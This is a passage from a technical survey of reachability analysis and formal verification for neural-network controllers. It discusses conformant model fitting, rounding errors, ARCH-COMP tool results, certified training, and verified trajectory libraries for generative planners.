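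When there are several disturbances, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) find the widths with a linear program (*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*). The program makes the reachable sets as small as possible while keeping every measurement inside its set. Lützow and colleagues tested this in eight runs of a car brake on a test bench. The runs differed in temperature and in whether the disc was dry, wet or corroded. They fitted six widths to six of the runs, and the resulting sets also contained the measurements from the other two.

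The statistical guarantee is much weaker than this success suggests. It assumes that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new run then stays inside the sets with an expected probability of at least 1 − p/(n + 1), where p is the number of fitted parameters and n the number of runs. With six parameters and six runs, the bound is 14%. Even that bound assumes that the rest of the model was determined from separate data, but here it was determined from the same six runs. With six parameters, a bound of 99% would take 599 runs. Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that useful guarantees need considerably more tests than they used.

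They then doubled the gain of the brake's pressure controller. The pressure rose faster, and between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds the measurements left the old reachable sets. To cover the new run, the linear program widened the allowance for pressure build-up by about a third and nearly tripled the one for torque. Retraining a learned controller creates the same problem, because the machine then receives inputs that are not in the old recordings.

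*Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* by Pantazis and Chong (2026) addresses part of this problem by fitting reachable sets directly to recorded trajectories, without a model. The method can require the sets to contain every trajectory within a chosen distance of a recorded one, and it gives a bound that weakens gradually as the distribution of new trajectories moves away from the original distribution. A penalty weight controls how readily the method leaves out unusual trajectories. Leaving out more of them makes the sets smaller but generally weakens the guarantee.

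Feedback causes a further difficulty, because conformance compares outputs one time step at a time. Suppose a machine's first two outputs are either both 1 or both −1, while the model produces 1 then −1, or −1 then 1. The model is conformant, since each output can be 1 or −1 in both systems. But if a controller adds the first output to the second, the machine ends at 2 or −2, while the model ends at 0. Lützow and colleagues prove that conformance survives feedback, as well as connections in series and in parallel. The example shows that, for feedback, this can hold only if the calculation combines every possible first output with every possible second one. That gives −2, 0 and 2, which covers the machine but ignores the link between the outputs. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) instead combines model identification with controller design.

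A wider disturbance set can also hide an effect that a better model would predict. In *To Learn or Not to Learn*, Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026) fit conformant disturbance sets to decide whether reinforcement learning is worth trying. They simulate one MPC scheme that ignores the disturbances and another that is given them in advance. If advance knowledge barely lowers the control cost, they conclude that learning would not help much. Otherwise, they test whether the model's errors depend on the state and input, since only such errors are learnable. In a quadrotor example, the fitted set included the ground effect (the extra lift near the ground). A fixed disturbance set must allow this lift at every height, so even the exact reachable set of such a model is too large, and a better model of the lift would remove the excess.

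### Errors in sensors and arithmetic

A controller acts on an estimate of the state, so a reachable set computed without approximation error can still be too small if it ignores the estimation error. In the earlier example of a copied controller, the teacher's gain of 0.7 gave the closed loop x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + w(k), with w between −0.1 and 0.1. With perfect measurements, a state that starts at zero stays between −0.2 and 0.2. If the measurement can be wrong by up to 0.1, the feedback adds an error of up to 0.07 at each step, and the bounds widen to −0.34 and 0.34.

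The remedy is to treat the estimation error as another disturbance, as Lin and colleagues did for their taxiing aircraft. The result of the analysis then depends on the assumed error bound, and their original controller failed when that bound was slightly wider.

Rounding errors can invalidate even an exact verifier's guarantee. Neural networks often run in single precision, which stores about seven significant digits. Suppose a network adds 100,000,000 to its input and subtracts it again in the next layer. In exact arithmetic, the output equals the input, so a verifier can prove that any input above 0.5 gives an output above 0.5. In single precision, an input between 0 and 1 is lost to rounding in the addition, and the output is 0. Ordinary networks do not contain such extreme numbers, but smaller errors can matter when the proven property holds by only a small margin. Jia and Rinard (2021),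 in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that fooled a network even though a verifier with exact search had certified it as robust against them.

Interval arithmetic prevents such errors in the verifier by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The competition tool JuliaReach uses it for the plant. But the proof covers the deployed controller only if it also allows for rounding on the machine that runs it. A slightly loose enclosure can leave room for unmodelled rounding errors, although nobody can rely on that room without measuring it.

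### Certifying more controllers

An enclosure that lies inside another passes every safety test that the larger one passes. Less error can therefore only increase the number of controllers that engineers can certify. With an exact set, they could certify every safe controller and no unsafe one.

Tests of different tools on the same controller show how much approximation error matters. Schilling and colleagues studied a neural network with 500 neurons that has to steer a unicycle into a small target after ten seconds. The tool NNV passes sets between the network and the plant without keeping track of how the input depends on the state. Its sets quickly lost precision, and it ran out of memory before the end. JuliaReach keeps more of this dependence. Its first enclosure fitted inside the target for three of the four state variables and narrowly missed for the fourth. After splitting the starting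 set into 24 boxes, JuliaReach proved in 93 seconds that the controller works. A third tool, Sherlock, needed no splitting but took 525 seconds. Similarly, ReachLP failed to show that a stable loop was stable, while the extremal hulls of Lew and colleagues remained small.

The latest competition results point the same way. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in the report for 2025, attribute NNV's unsolved problems to the looseness of its approach. NNV did not take part in 2026, when four tools attempted the same twelve problems. All tools ran on the same hardware. These are some of the results for 2026:

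| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, 4 states | proved, 8 s | proved, 11 s | proved, 7 s |
| Cart with a rotating weight, 4 states | proved, 9 s | proved, 3 s | proved, 66 s |
| Double pendulum, 4 states | not proved | proved, 67 s | proved, 825 s |
| Quadrotor, 12 states | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | not proved |

No tool computes the tightest enclosures on every problem. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor safe only for a starting set a hundred times narrower than the full set in each of six state variables. CROWN-Reach handled the full set by splitting it into 1,024 pieces. CORA, which used polynomial zonotopes, was about a hundred times faster.

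Neither CORA nor JuliaReach could verify that a spacecraft keeps its speed below a limit that depends on its distance from the target, although the simulated trajectories looked safe. For a pole balanced on a cart, CORA succeeded only after reducing the starting set to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves about 2.6% of its volume. The controllers are small, with at most a thousand neurons.

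Sasaki and colleagues report that the verdicts barely changed between 2025 and 2026. The main improvement was speed. JuliaReach's developers reworked its Taylor-model software, cutting the time for the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

Sharper analysis cannot help a controller that is unsafe. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each found a trajectory on which the airplane controller in the competition violates its requirement. The double-pendulum controller labelled "more robust" also fails, though against a stricter requirement than the one in the table. For these controllers, engineers have to change the network, the requirement or the starting set.

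### The paradox of certified training

Evidence on whether tighter sets help training comes mainly from image classifiers. In certified training, a program bounds the network's outputs for all permitted changes to an image, such as shifts of up to a fixed amount in each pixel's brightness. It then trains the network on the worst case within those bounds. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network provably classifies correctly under every permitted change.

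The loosest common method passes only an interval for each neuron from one layer to the next. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović et al., 2022) compared it with tighter methods, including zonotopes and CROWN, and found that networks trained with intervals often had higher certified accuracy. On handwritten digits, certified accuracy was about 87% with intervals and about 70% with either zonotopes or CROWN.

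Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to two properties that can make tighter bounds harder to train with. One is discontinuity. CROWN encloses a ReLU unit between two straight lines, and its choice of lower line depends on whether the input range extends further above zero or below it. If the input v ranges from −1 to 0.99, CROWN uses the constant line at 0, so the lower bound on the output is 0. If v ranges from −1 to 1.01, it uses the line equal to v, and the bound drops to −1. A tiny change in the weights can therefore make the loss jump. With intervals, the lower bound is 0 in both cases.

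The other property is sensitivity. The slopes of CROWN's lines depend on the bounds from earlier layers, so a single weight can affect the final bound in many places, and a small training step may change the loss erratically. Zonotope bounds are also sensitive in this way, although they do not jump at a ReLU unit.

Interval training also changes the network so that interval bounds on it become tighter. A network can compute 0.5x directly, or as x − 0.5x along two separate paths. For x between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives ±0.5 for the direct version, which is exact, and ±1.5 for the other. Training on intervals favours the direct version. The looseness of a method on an ordinary network is therefore a poor predictor of its looseness on a network trained with it. But interval training leaves the network fewer ways to fit the data, and its accuracy on unaltered images usually drops.

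Later work weakened the paradox but did not remove the difficulty behind it. *Certified Training: Small Boxes Are All You Need* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2023) propagates only a small box around a damaging perturbation. The small box may miss the worst case, so a separate, precise verifier certifies the finished network. This improved both certified and ordinary accuracy. *Overcoming the Paradox of Certified Training with Gaussian Loss Smoothing* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) averages the loss over small random changes to the weights, which smooths out its jumps. Tight bounds then gave better results than the best existing methods in many settings with the same network. These results suggest that tight bounds are hard to optimise but not harmful in themselves.

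For controllers, this question appears to be untested. Wendl and colleagues, Shen and Chou, and Huang and colleagues all compare training on sets with training on points, and the ARCH-COMP navigation problem includes the same comparison. None of this work trains the same controller once with a loose enclosure and once with a tight one and checks both with the same verifier. The tools for such an experiment exist, because immrax can train through interval bounds on the closed loop and DiffReach can train through Taylor models.

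There is reason to expect a different answer for controllers, because a loose bound can move training in the wrong direction. Suppose x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) with u = −Kx, and the state lies between −1 and 1. If the enclosure keeps the link between x and u, the next state lies within |1.2 − K| of zero, and training to shrink the set leads to K = 1.2. If the tool passes on only an interval for u, the bound becomes 1.2 + K. Training to shrink that bound drives K to zero, which removes the feedback and lets the state grow by 20% at every step.

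It seems important that the enclosure keeps the dependence of the input on the state, but beyond that, making it tighter during training may help the controller little. For example, the zonotopes of Huang and colleagues were still very loose after training, but training on them worked better than adversarial training.

### Making the controller easier to analyse

The main argument against working on sharper analysis is that changing the controller helps more. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, make this case for planners that produce trajectories with diffusion models or vision-language models. Such planners often have millions of parameters, while verification tools can handle only a few hundred neurons. Nath and colleagues do not verify the planner.

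1. The planner proposes a trajectory, which then stays fixed.
2. A small neural network steers the robot along it. The network receives the differences between the current state and the next few points of the trajectory, and most versions have two hidden layers of eight neurons.
3. A tool based on CROWN encloses every state the robot can reach over 100 time steps, for a box of starting states and bounded disturbances.
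4. If the enclosures avoid all obstacles and end in the goal, the trajectory goes into a library.

When the robot moves, the planner proposes a new trajectory, and the robot follows the closest one in the library. The planner influences which safe trajectory the robot takes, but its mistakes cannot make the robot leave the certified set. This guarantee assumes that the model and the disturbance bounds are right, and it holds only at the time steps.

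In simulations with a planar quadrotor, 78.5% of 126 trajectories from a diffusion model were safe when the quadrotor executed them directly, and 94.4% were safe when the small network corrected deviations. All library trajectories are provably safe from the same starting set. The library made a larger difference for a vision-language model that planned for a unicycle robot. Without it, only 16% of 50 trials were safe, even though the small network was tracking the plans.

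A robot restricted to a library of trajectories loses some freedom, but Nath and colleagues prove that, without disturbances, its path approaches the desired one as the library grows. For example, if 5% of the planner's attempts produce a trajectory close enough to the desired one, 60 attempts are enough to include a close match with 95% probability. The theorem assumes that the robot can safely track the desired trajectory and those close to it.

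An experiment on network size supports the choice of a small controller. When Nath and colleagues enlarged the tracking network, it fit its training data more accurately and the true reachable set shrank, but the computed enclosure grew because the analysis became looser. For a planner with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, the enclosure grew without limit while the simulated trajectories stayed close together.

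The best reply comes from the same experiment, in which the larger networks were better controllers and only the loose analysis prevented Nath and colleagues from certifying them. A sharper method would let a robot use a larger network and stay closer to its plan. Nath and colleagues intend to try tighter bounds based on branch and bound, but they have not yet shown how much larger the certified networks could be.

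In the pendulum study of Junnarkar and colleagues, switching to a better verifier enlarged the certified region far more than retraining did. The initial bound was very crude and the system had four state variables, so larger systems may gain much less. Sharper analysis is also the only option when engineers cannot retrain a controller, such as one a supplier provides as a finished product.

The extra computation happens before the robot moves, so long running times are more acceptable. For the 12-state quadrotor, Nath and colleagues needed 36 minutes to compute sets enclosing five seconds of flight, even with the small network. Once the sets exist, checking a library of them against new obstacles takes about 0.12 seconds.

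In practice, engineers can combine the two approaches. For the navigation problem in ARCH-COMP, CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 640 pieces to verify the controller from ordinary training, but only 25 to verify the one from set-based training. Immrax verified only the set-trained controller, using 225 pieces. Set-based training reduced the work of verification, but both tools still split the starting set.
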